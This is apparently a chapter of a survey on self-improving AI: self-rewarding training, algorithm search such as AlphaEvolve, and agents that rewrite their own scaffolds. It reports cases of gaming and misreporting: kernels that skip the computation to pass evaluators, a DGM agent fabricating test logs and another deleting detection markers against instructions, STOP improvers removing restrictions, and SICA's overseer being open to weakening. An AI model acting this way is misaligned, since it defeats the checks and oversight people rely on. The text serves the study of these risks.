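Tom Schaul lists three conditions under which a closed system could master any ability. Its feedback must be informative and match the real goal, its experience must be broad enough, and it must have enough capacity. Self-rewarding models tend to fail the feedback condition, and training loops whose answers become less varied fail the experience condition.

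Even AlphaGo Zero's loop was partly open, because the result of each game provided information that the network did not have. A proof checker does the same for mathematics. The limits apply most clearly to loops in which only the model evaluates its output, and even there they do not rule out a useful gain at the start. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop whose reward is the log-probability that the model already gives to an answer. Training concentrates probability on answers that the model already favoured, which helps if those answers are usually right. Chen and colleagues conclude that practical systems do not need to be fully closed, and that nobody knows how little outside information is enough.

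### Assessing the trained model

All these methods store their results in the weights, so anything harmful the model learns is spread across them and hard to remove, as the coding agent's workaround was after training. The training data is easier to inspect because it is text, but there is too much of it to read. Suppose one in 10,000 of Self-Instruct's examples encouraged the model to ignore access rules. The dataset would contain about eight of them, and a random sample of 200 would include at least one only 2% of the time. A program can search all the examples, but only for patterns that someone has thought of. Even reading every example would not be enough, because later experiments found that models can pass on traits through data that looks innocuous.

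STaR also shows that restarting from clean weights does not necessarily remove a fault. Each round retrains the original GPT-J on reasoning written by the latest model, so a fault in that model can pass to the next one through the text. To remove it, a developer would have to trace which examples came from affected models and regenerate them.

A judge with the same weights as the student is a poor safeguard against such faults. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that rewards based on a model's confidence reinforce its most confident mistakes. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a model can correct an error in a user's text but miss the same error in its own. Even a separate judge may share the student's biases if both were trained on similar data.

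The judge also differs in what a developer can hold constant:

| Method | What selects or scores the answers | Does it change between rounds? |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | Known answers | No |
| Self-Instruct | Rules about wording and format | No |
| Constitutional AI | Preference model based on principles and human choices | No, once trained |
| Self-rewarding models | The model in training | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Tests or known answers | No |
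| Self-distillation | The same model with extra information | Yes, if the teacher uses the latest weights |

As with self-play, developers need to run the same outside safety tests on each new checkpoint, especially if the judge changes. The tests should also cover behaviour that was not part of the training, because reward hacking learned on one task can spread to others.

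## From 2023: language models that search for better algorithms

A language model can also help build AI systems without training on its own output. In algorithm search, the model stays frozen and writes programs, which an automatic evaluator scores. The result is code that people can read, and some of it now runs inside the systems that train new language models.

### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google DeepMind's FunSearch was the first system to use a language model to make discoveries on established open problems. One of these was the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions in each dimension, so that no three lie on a line. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points.

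People wrote most of the program. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the point with the highest priority that does not complete a line. FunSearch rewrote only the function that assigns the priorities, which at first gave every point the same value. The search repeats four steps:

1. It picks one of several separate populations of programs, called islands, and draws two programs from it, favouring short ones with high scores.
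2. It shows both to the language model, the worse one first, and the model writes a further version.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and discards it if it fails, takes too long or produces an invalid set.
4. A valid program goes into the store with its score, which here is the size of its set.

The islands stop variants of one early success from taking over the store. FunSearch periodically empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island.

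The experiments used on the order of a million samples from Codey, a Google coding model with no special training on these problems. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, more than anyone had found before. Luck played a large part, since only four of 140 runs reached this result, according to *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026).

### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, which runs the same loop with stronger models. FunSearch evolves a single function of up to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can edit files of several hundred lines and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. It can spend about 100 hours of computing time evaluating one program, so the evaluator can train a neural network and measure the result. To preserve variety, it combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, a method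 that keeps the best candidate of each distinct type. It can also evolve the language model's instructions, so part of the improvement procedure can itself change.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method for such matrices, from 1969, needed 49.

People still supply the evaluator, and this can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

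Google also used AlphaEvolve on the software and hardware behind its own AI models. In the table below, a kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU or another AI chip.

| Component | Result | How Google checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity | Simulation on workloads the search had not used, then measurements in operation |
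| Rule for dividing up matrix multiplications in a kernel that trains Gemini | Kernel 23% faster, Gemini's training time 1% shorter | Timing on matrix sizes the search had not used |
| Compiled code for attention, a core operation of language models | 32% faster | Random inputs during the search, then expert review covering all inputs |
| Arithmetic circuit in a Google AI chip | Fewer bits in the circuit | Validation by the chip's designers |

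### Savings and compounding gains

The 1% reduction in Gemini's training time applies to every later training run that uses the kernel, but it does not grow. A kernel that is 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so a 1% saving overall implies that this kernel took up about 5% of training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved.

If every new generation of Gemini cut training time by another 1%, training would take about 10% less time after ten generations. But the compounding that matters for recursive self-improvement happens only if each gain makes the next search more productive. If each gain is much smaller than the last, the total soon levels off, which is why Chalmers's argument depends on proportionate gains.

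There is some evidence that one gain contributes to the next. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger language models, so a better Gemini should make a better AlphaEvolve. The search also saves engineers' time, which could speed up development more than the faster kernel does. It reduced work on the kernel from months to days according to Novikov and colleagues, or from weeks to days according to Google DeepMind's announcement (2025). Novikov and colleagues describe the gains to AlphaEvolve's own infrastructure and models as "moderate" and say that each turn of the feedback loop takes months.

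### The systems of 2026

By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. In an update also titled *AlphaEvolve*, Google DeepMind reports that the system found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast store of data) in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. This gain was far bigger than Google's 1%, perhaps because Google's engineers had already optimised their code heavily.

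The method has also spread beyond Google. The open-source system described in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, says its open-source ShinkaEvolve solved an optimisation problem with only 150 samples and wrote a new loss function for balancing work among the parts of a large model.

*Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) presents teams of Gemini 4 agents that redesign programs for quantum computers. The agents made a common routine for calculating arcsines 290 times faster and reduced the computation needed for a fusion simulation by a factor of 11.8. Some of these programs cannot be fully tested on ordinary computers or today's small quantum processors. As the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法*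 (2026), the agents therefore had to prove each result correct in Lean, while people chose the research directions and wrote the specifications.

### DiscoPOP: a loss function written by a language model

Unlike a faster kernel, which should leave the trained model essentially unchanged, a new loss function changes what the model learns. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write replacements for the loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO), the training method behind the self-rewarding models. GPT-4 proposed each formula as code. A program checked that the code ran, trained a seven-billion-parameter model with it and reported the model's score on a dialogue benchmark to GPT-4, which then proposed another formula. The search tried about 100 formulas.

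Let ρ be the difference between the two log ratios in DPO's formula, which measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. In this notation, DPO minimises log(1 + exp(−βρ)). The formula that Lu and colleagues named DiscoPOP blends this with an exponential loss:

f = (1 − s) log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + s exp(−βρ), where s = σ(βρ/0.05)

The DiscoPOP model won 13.2% of comparisons with GPT-4 in a dialogue test that the search had not used, and the DPO model won 11.2%. Each figure has a standard error of about one point, so chance could explain much of the difference. DPO did slightly better on summarising.

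DiscoPOP also has a flaw visible in a plot of its formula. The loss is 0.85 at the start of training, when ρ = 0. As βρ increases, the loss rises to 0.88 at βρ ≈ 0.07 before it begins to fall, but if βρ decreases instead, the loss falls immediately, to 0.79 at βρ ≈ −0.12. The model can therefore reduce its loss at first by moving towards the rejected answer, and it has to get past a small increase in loss to learn the right preference.

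The search always used a β of 0.05. With β at 0.01, ρ has to move five times as far to cross the hump. When Lu and colleagues trained a model with this setting to write positive film reviews, it wrote mostly negative ones, and they suspect it was stuck in the dip on the wrong side. With β at 2.5 or 5, the loss spiked and the model's outputs stopped being valid numbers. The search had selected a component that worked at the β used in the search but caused faults in models trained with these other values.

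### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write and evolve kernels for Nvidia's GPUs. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quotes the company's claim of speedups "as high as 10—100x" over the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Outside users soon found that some of the kernels did not perform the required computation. One user measured a threefold slowdown, according to *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a TechCrunch report reposted by Kowatek.

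The search had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid the check on their results. It had not been instructed to exploit flaws, but it favoured fast kernels, and a kernel that skips the calculation is very fast. Sakana AI apologised, tightened the evaluation and promised a revised paper.

That paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* by Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), reports a new run on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the usual benchmark for such systems. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times after they excluded flawed tasks. In some of these tasks, the correct outputs were so small that the test's tolerance for rounding errors could hide a wrong answer. In others, the output hardly varied from one test to the next. Kernels that exploited such flaws appeared to run 50 to 120 times faster than the originals.

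KernelBench also tested each kernel on only one configuration of inputs. Lange and colleagues built a benchmark that varies the inputs and starting conditions, and their system still achieved speedups of up to 2.5 times on it. They also added language models as judges to filter out bad kernels before the hardware tests. These judges were right 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error, so they can save testing time but cannot replace the tests.

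New exploits continued to appear. *Case Study*, published by the company Wafer in January 2026, describes a kernel that seemed to give a 104-fold speedup but was reading meaningless data from memory. The kernel passed every check until Wafer added one that tested whether the same input always gave the same output.

### Checking a component

Inspectors can read and test a machine-written component separately from the rest of the system. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, for example, is a single formula:

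score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processing capacity that a job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. The data centre's scheduler prefers the machine with the highest score. If c and m are both 0.5, the score is −3. If c is 0.2 and m is 0.8, the score is −5.25, because the job would use most of the memory and leave too little for other jobs to use the remaining processing capacity. A reviewer can also see that the formula divides by zero if a job requests no memory, and can check whether such jobs occur. The formula only ranks machines that the scheduler has already determined can run the job, so a bad ranking could waste capacity but could not put a job on an unsuitable machine.

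Engineers cannot review a change to a model's weights this way. Comparing two checkpoints shows billions of altered numbers, and the effect of each depends on the others. Google considered a neural network trained by reinforcement learning for the scheduling task, but chose AlphaEvolve's code partly because engineers could understand it, debug it and predict its behavior.

Readable code can still be wrong. Suppose a kernel gives a wrong result for one input in a million. Ten thousand random tests would miss the fault 99% of the time, but a training run that called the kernel a billion times would encounter it about 1,000 times. Search makes this worse because it favours any shortcut that the tests don't detect. Stronger evidence comes from having experts check that the code is correct for all possible inputs, as Google did for its attention code. A Lean proof can rule out such faults if the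 specification describes what the developers need and the hardware behaves as the proof assumes.

A new loss function such as DiscoPOP can't be verified by checking that it matches an existing one such as DPO, because it is supposed to behave differently. A proof that the code implements the formula would not show whether the formula trains good models. Developers have to train models with the loss function at several settings and test them, including for properties the search did not score, such as refusing dangerous requests.

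As with a learned learning rule, a fault in a shared component can affect every model trained with it. Replacing the component takes one edit, but the models already trained keep whatever they learned from it. Developers therefore need to record which version of each component they used for each model, so they can find and retest the affected checkpoints. The frozen model that proposed the code does not need a new assessment, because it has not changed.

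## From 2023: agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

Algorithm search improves programs but does not change the agent that does the searching. From 2023, researchers applied the same loop to the agent's scaffold, the code that surrounds its language model. The model reads this code and proposes a change, and the result's benchmark score determines what happens to it. The model's weights stay frozen. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that writers on software agents now call such loops recursive self-improvement. Only a few of the experiments test whether the improved agent is also better at making the next improvement, which is the stricter sense of the term.

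### STOP and automated agent design

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with an "improver", a short program I that takes a scoring function u, a current solution s and a language model L, and returns a better solution, s′ = I(u, s, L). The first improver simply asked GPT-4 for several candidates and returned the one with the highest score. Because an improver is itself code, it can also work on its own text:

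Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L), where û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L))

The score û is the average quality of the solutions that an improver produces on a set of tasks, D.

In the main test, a program had to find the hidden rule used to label strings of ten bits, even though some of the labels were wrong. With GPT-4, average accuracy on new instances rose over the first three rounds of self-improvement. An improver from the fourth round also beat the original on five other tasks. Its score on one task, which involved satisfying a set of logical conditions, was 75.1%, up from 21.2%. With GPT-3.5, self-improvement made average performance worse, and only 12% of runs gained 3% or more.

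Zelikman and colleagues did not call this full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4 itself never changed. They also pointed out that an improver may get better at the tasks without getting better at improving itself.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), or ADAS, treats the design of whole agents as a search with the same parts as architecture search: a search space, a search algorithm and an evaluation function. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) describes the search cycle. A meta-agent reads some of the earlier agents and their scores, then writes and debugs a new agent. The program scores the new agent and adds it to the archive. The meta-agent never changes, so a better agent does not improve the search.

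### SICA

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, removed the division between the agent that works and the agent that designs. In their system, SICA, the best agent so far studies the archive, chooses an improvement and edits the agent's code to produce the next version. "Best" means the highest value of

U = 0.5p + 0.25(1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25(1 − min(1, time/300 s))

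where p is the benchmark score and the other terms reward low cost and speed. An agent that runs out of time on a task gets half the value.

One of the benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real open-source software problems that people have checked are solvable. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, SICA's success rate on 50 of these tasks rose from 17% to 53%. The rise was uneven, with scores of 47% in round 9, 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. With 50 tasks, the standard error is about seven points, so luck probably contributed to the peak, as it does to the winning score in an architecture search. Robeyns and colleagues add that their five-minute time limit held back the first agent, and that much of the early gain came from faster file editing.

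SICA improved little on mathematics and science questions. The reasoning model it could call already scored 87% on the mathematics test and 79% on the science test alone, while the whole agent started at an average of 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of SICA's added reasoning steps interrupted the model's own reasoning.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

SICA always builds on its best agent, and Robeyns and colleagues found that a poor early idea often shaped the ideas that followed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept more lines of development open. Their system, the DGM, relies on test results where the Gödel machine needed proofs. Each round has five steps:

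1. The program draws a parent from an archive of agents. An agent's chance rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but it never reaches zero.
2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's benchmark tests and proposes one feature to add.
3. The parent receives the proposal as an ordinary coding task and carries it out on a copy of its own code.
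4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two continues to 200.
5. The archive keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The first agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a command line and a simple file editor. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. A separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent that scored 30.7% scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, so about seven points of that score did not carry over to the full benchmark.

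The changes resemble those a human engineer might make. The DGM learned to view part of a file by line number, to replace a single passage instead of a whole file, and to write several solutions and have a model choose among them. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a search that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

Zhang and colleagues removed each of the system's two main features in turn. In one test, the original agent wrote every modification, as in ADAS. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. In the other, the program kept no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change held back everything after it. The full system beat both versions on both benchmarks. The first comparison suggests that the agents got better at modifying agents, though the only evidence for this is the final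 coding scores.

The evolved scaffold also worked with models that were not used in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the figures were 23.0% and 33.0%. This is good evidence that the improvements were not specific to one model. A developer can therefore evolve a scaffold around one model and then attach it to another. Tests of the second model in its old scaffold would give little idea of what it can do in the evolved one.

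The absolute scores are now dated. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a successor that reached 93.3% on Polyglot, but that successor used a much newer model, so the scores cannot be used to compare the two methods.

### High scores and good descendants

SICA and the DGM both favour parents with high benchmark scores, on the assumption that a better coder will also produce better coders. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the trees of agents that each method had grown, by comparing the score the method used to judge each agent with the best score among that agent's descendants. A high score was a weak guide to how good an agent's descendants would be. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for the DGM. On Polyglot, it was 0.27 for SICA and 0.38 for the DGM.

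Their own system, the HGM, judges an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor together with all its descendants:

value of agent a = tasks passed by a's clade / tasks attempted by a's clade

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tasks and its two children pass 20 each, while agent B passes 24 and its two children pass 33 each. The DGM would be more likely to build on A, all else being equal. The HGM gives A a value of 70/180, or 39%, and B a value of 90/180, or 50%, so it is more likely to build on B. This measure correlated with the best descendant's score at 0.78 and 0.63, after Wang and colleagues removed the test results that would have made the comparison circular.

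All three systems started at 40% on the 60 tasks. The HGM reached 56.7%, the DGM 53.3% and SICA 50.0%. The HGM solved only two more tasks than the DGM, but it used less than half the processor time (517 hours against 1,231). A longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks raised the score of an agent based on GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. The gain was smaller, from 34.8% to 40.1%, on tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used.

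Wang and colleagues measured only coding success, but the same mismatch could occur with safety. An agent may pass every safety test and still write descendants that fail them, so an assessor would need to test the descendants too.

### Hyperagents

The DGM's agents cannot edit the hand-written procedure that uses the test logs to determine what to change next. This procedure was designed for coding and works badly elsewhere. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) makes it part of the editable program. A hyperagent has a task agent, which does the work, and a meta-agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. In the main experiments, the language models, the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents all stayed fixed.

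On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the DGM had, but in other fields they outperformed the original DGM. When the task was to predict whether machine-learning conferences had accepted a paper, the hyperagents' median score on test papers rose from 0 to 0.71, while the original DGM stayed at 0. A DGM that the researchers had customised by hand for the task reached 0.59, and its difference from the hyperagents was not statistically significant. The starting score was 0 because the answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the correct format.

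Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the agents had become better at making improvements. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, froze their meta-agents, and gave each meta-agent 50 attempts to produce a better grader for olympiad mathematics solutions. The original meta-agent had a median gain of zero, while the evolved ones achieved large gains. Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta-agent rather than the accompanying task code. The hyperagents had added a lasting memory and a record of how each version performed, both of which help in any field.

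This is more direct evidence of recursive self-improvement in the strict sense than the DGM's ablation, because it holds the improver fixed and measures what that improver can produce. However, the mathematics grader began with a formatting failure, so some of its gain may have been easy to obtain. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating or unbounded improvement.

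### AIDE² and its hidden tests

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied the method to an agent that carries out machine-learning engineering. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a public score to improve, works until it has spent a fixed budget and returns one solution. The program then scores this solution on private data that the agent never sees. The agent's grade is the average private score over T tasks:

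g(a) = (1/T) Σₜ rₜ(private)(x̂ₜ)

where x̂ₜ is the solution that agent a returned for task t. In the outer loop, another agent reads the grades and rewrites the research agent's code. A rewrite becomes the new base only if its grade beats the best so far. The fixed budget prevents a rewrite from winning simply by spending more, and the private data make it harder to win by exploiting the public score.

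In an eight-day run, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A production agent that engineers at Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent from the main run matched or beat the production agent on four benchmarks outside the search. One of these, weather forecasting, was unlike any of the tasks used for selection.

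The final agent also reward hacked less often, although the grade did not measure this. Srikanth and colleagues had agents speed up GPU kernels in isolation, then checked whether the kernels were still faster when used to train a real network. The reward hacking rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the production agent. Each rate covers 38 cases, so the final agent reward hacked in only about three fewer cases than the production agent. Srikanth and colleagues could not determine which rewrites caused the fall.

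During the main run, the human-built production agent did every rewrite, so the improved agents did not design their successors. Srikanth and colleagues tested an improved agent in that role separately, in what they call an ignition test. They ran the outer loop three times with an agent from the middle of the main run and three times with the production agent, for 50 steps per run. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. Three runs each were too few to show which agent was the better improver, and more would have been too expensive.

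### How a loop defeated its own check

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes agents that pretended to use tools. One fabricated a log of its code passing tests that the agent had never run. The log then became part of the agent's context, and the agent proceeded as though the tests had passed.

The researchers asked the DGM to fix this problem and scored the results. The scoring program used special markers in the agents' records to detect invented tool use. Many of the resulting agents contained genuine fixes, but one achieved a perfect score by removing the markers, despite an explicit instruction to leave them alone. The program then found no invented tool use, whether or not any had occurred. The researchers caught this because the archive records every change to every agent.

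This is reward hacking at the level of the scaffold, and it resembles what EURISKO's heuristic H59 did to its worth score. In both cases, the program could edit something that the evaluator relied on. The research agent could not see AIDE²'s private data, which may be one reason its reward hacking did not increase.

Zelikman and colleagues measured how often a model writes such changes before any selection takes place. Of 10,000 revisions of STOP's first improver, 0.42% of GPT-4's and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's removed a restriction on how the code could run. A written warning made no significant difference. These models are old, and the rates could be very different today. But even a rate this low matters if breaking the rule raises a program's score, because selection will then favour programs that break it. This happened with computing budgets in the same study. When nothing enforced the budgets,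 most programs stayed within them at first, but those that exceeded them did better, so the improver came to favour those programs.

### How far can a frozen model go?

All these systems keep the weights fixed, which might seem to limit how far they can improve. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that the limit is real but less reassuring than it looks. Let V(z) be the quality of a draft z, and suppose that round t of revision raises the expected quality by at least ηₜ. If no reachable draft can be better than some ceiling B, then

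η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V(z₀)

where z₀ is the first draft. If quality starts at 0.2 and the ceiling is 0.8, for example, all the gains together cannot exceed 0.6, and the loop can have at most 12 rounds that each gain 0.05. The gains must eventually shrink towards zero. If they instead stayed above some fixed amount forever, quality would pass any ceiling.

The argument then adds two assumptions about an agent with frozen weights W and a changeable scaffold C:

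- Rewriting C can enlarge the set of changes that the agent is able to reach, even though W stays the same.
- No scaffold that the model can construct will take quality above a final limit, V*(W), which depends on the weights.

Together they imply that a frozen model guarantees an eventual ceiling but not steady behaviour before then. Suppose a coding agent writes a script that lets it test one component in isolation, and keeps the script for later rounds. It can now check repairs that it couldn't check before, so its gains may rise again after levelling off, and an auditor who looked only at the model's weights would not detect the change.

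The inequality is elementary, and on a benchmark it holds trivially because no agent can solve more than 100% of the tasks. Whether the assumptions are true matters more, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues present them as assumptions rather than results.

Their data are descriptive. They gave agents based on two Claude models four rounds to fix each of 55 software problems, and measured the average gain in each problem's best score so far. Between successive rounds, the gain fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 for the stronger model, and from 0.097 to 0.036 to 0.033 for the weaker one. The gains shrank as predicted, but there are other possible explanations. Solved problems could add no further gains, and the remaining ones were harder. The loop also stopped as soon as a problem passed.

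They also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), the amount of code changed fell as the session went on. But 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools showed the same pattern. People usually make large changes first and polish afterwards, so the decline can occur without a fixed set of reachable changes.

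Neither dataset comes from an agent that rewrites its scaffold. The experiment that would test the hypothesis, which Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues specify but did not run, holds the model fixed and compares four scaffolds:

| Scaffold | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| S0 | Write code without tools |
| S1 | Also run tests |
| S2 | Also search the code |
| S3 | Also write new tools and keep them for later rounds |

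Every agent would work on the same tasks and complete every round, even after a success. The researchers would record the gain per round and the coverage, which is the share of tasks an agent solves in at least one of k attempts. If scaffolds can extend what a frozen model can solve, coverage should level off higher for scaffolds that add new abilities, and only S3 should be able to raise its own plateau during a run. If coverage is the same for all four, these scaffolds do not extend what the model can solve, and an audit of the model alone would miss nothing on those tasks.

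The DGM's rise from 20% to 50% measures success on a single attempt, so it does not show whether the evolved agent solves tasks that the original could never solve or only solves more reliably what the original solved occasionally. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) cites a study that found that automatic scaffold evolution can overfit severely and may do no better than simple ways of giving the original agent more computation.

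The evidence for the final limit is better. Zhou had a frozen DeepSeek model rewrite its own scaffold for a set of text-based games. Progress rose by 15 to 39 percentage points on four games of moderate difficulty, but not at all on NetHack, which was beyond the model's ability. *SIA-W* reports that updating the weights after improving the scaffold added 16 percentage points on a legal classification test over improving the scaffold alone. Neither result shows where the limit is, since a better scaffold might exist. A developer can also raise the limit by replacing the model and keeping the evolved scaffold.

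### Readable changes, editable safeguards

The systems differ in which agent writes the changes and whether the loop can change that agent:

| System | What writes the next version | Can the loop change the writer? |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The current improver | Yes |
| ADAS | A fixed meta-agent | No |
| SICA | The best agent so far | Yes |
| DGM | A parent from the archive | Yes, except the procedure that writes its instructions |
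| Hyperagents | A parent from the archive | Yes |
| AIDE², main run | A human-built agent | No |

All of these systems share the main advantage of algorithm search, which is that inspectors can read what changed. Restoring the old files restores the old agent, although it does not undo what the agent did to other systems. If a bad change has already passed to descendants, an archive like the DGM's shows which ones to withdraw.

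The amount of code reduces this advantage. AIDE² produced about 12 rewrites a day. Reviewers could have skipped all but the seven it accepted, but the DGM would leave them more to review, because it keeps almost every agent that still works, and any of them may become a parent. Reviewers may also read the code and still not understand it. Srikanth and colleagues describe their final agents as hard to interpret and do not know which components produce the gains. One rule was supposed to stop the agent from choosing solutions with lucky scores, but when they replayed it on past runs, they found that it had never changed a choice.

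Another problem is that the scaffold often contains the safeguards. SICA includes an overseer, a language model that checks the running agent every 30 seconds and can stop it. Robeyns and colleagues let SICA modify the overseer along with everything else. Each check costs money, and SICA's formula rewards low cost and has no penalty for reduced oversight, so an edit that ran the overseer less often could raise the score.

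AIDE² is a milder example. The scoring script for one task crashed whenever a test case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented the crash. Srikanth and colleagues note that the agent repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the patch changed how the hidden scoring behaved, and an agent that can repair its evaluator may also be able to weaken it.

Robeyns and colleagues suggest adding safety tests to the benchmarks, so that each agent must pass them before it writes the next version. But a safety score inside the loop becomes another target to optimize, and an agent that can access the check may disable it, as the DGM's missing markers show. In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues propose a part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest, and that the agent cannot modify. Lenat protected EURISKO's code for the same reason. Zhou's system similarly keeps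 the top-level rewriting code, the scoring and the division of the data out of the model's reach. Safety tests would be most informative if they were also hidden, like AIDE²'s private data, and if the developer excluded some of them from selection altogether.

The agent needs new tests after each accepted rewrite, as it does after saving a new skill, but the frozen model does not. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that AI companies mostly reassess their systems after training, and propose that auditors also monitor whether a scaffold is extending itself. Retesting after every rewrite would be expensive, but a developer could run the loop in isolation and fully assess only the version chosen for release. This works only if the agent stops rewriting itself after release.

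## From 2023: memory, skills and weight updates after release

Many agents keep learning after release. Chen and colleagues sort these changes by how long they last. A correction to a draft disappears when the task ends, a temporary change to the weights lasts for a session, and saved memories and skills accumulate indefinitely. Some systems also make weight changes that their developers intend to keep.

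### Written lessons and stored code

The simplest method is for an agent to write a note after it fails. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), one model attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and another model turns the record of a failure into a short lesson. The program adds the lesson to the prompt for the next attempt at the same task. It keeps only the last one to three lessons to save prompt space, and the weights never change.

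One test used 134 simulated household tasks, such as finding a spatula in a drawer. The agent followed a fixed rule to stop and reflect if it kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. Using its written lessons, the agent completed 130 of the tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. An agent that retried without lessons stopped improving after six or seven rounds. On questions about Wikipedia articles, a written lesson raised accuracy by eight percentage points more than a plain record of the last attempt did.

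Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, stored code instead of advice. Their agent explored the video game Minecraft using a frozen GPT-4:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's situation, such as making a stone shovel.
2. It writes a program for the task, runs it, and revises it for up to four rounds using error messages and feedback from the game.
3. Another copy of GPT-4 judges whether the agent has completed the task.
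4. If so, the system saves the program in a library, along with a description of what it does.
5. For later tasks, the system retrieves the five programs whose descriptions match best, and GPT-4 can build new programs out of them.

The library remained useful in a new game world. Starting with an empty inventory, the agent took an average of 18 to 21 rounds of prompting to make each of four new items with the library, compared with 26 to 36 without it. A different agent, AutoGPT, failed all 12 attempts to make these items on its own, but succeeded in four of 12 with Voyager's library. A skill library can therefore transfer behaviour to an agent that nobody has tested with it.

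Later systems changed what agents store and how they edit it. *ReasoningBank* (2025) extracts general strategies from past tasks. On a set of online shopping tasks, it scored 46.5 when it learned only from successes and 49.7 when it also learned from failures. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes "context collapse", in which a model that repeatedly rewrites its notes gradually loses the details. The paper's system instead makes small, separate edits to a growing "playbook".

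### Memory in the products of 2026

Several widely used products now work this way. GitHub (2026) describes a memory shared by its Copilot agents, which write code, review it and run commands. For example, an agent may notice that a version number has to match in three files. It saves this fact, the reason it matters and the three locations. When another agent starts work on the same repository (a project's collection of code), the system adds the most recent memories to that agent's prompt. The agent has instructions to check the code at the saved locations before relying on a memory, and to save a corrected version if the code contradicts it.

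In a test with real users, developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it did not. Users at first had to turn memory on themselves, but GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) announced in March that subscribers to those two plans would have it unless they turned it off.

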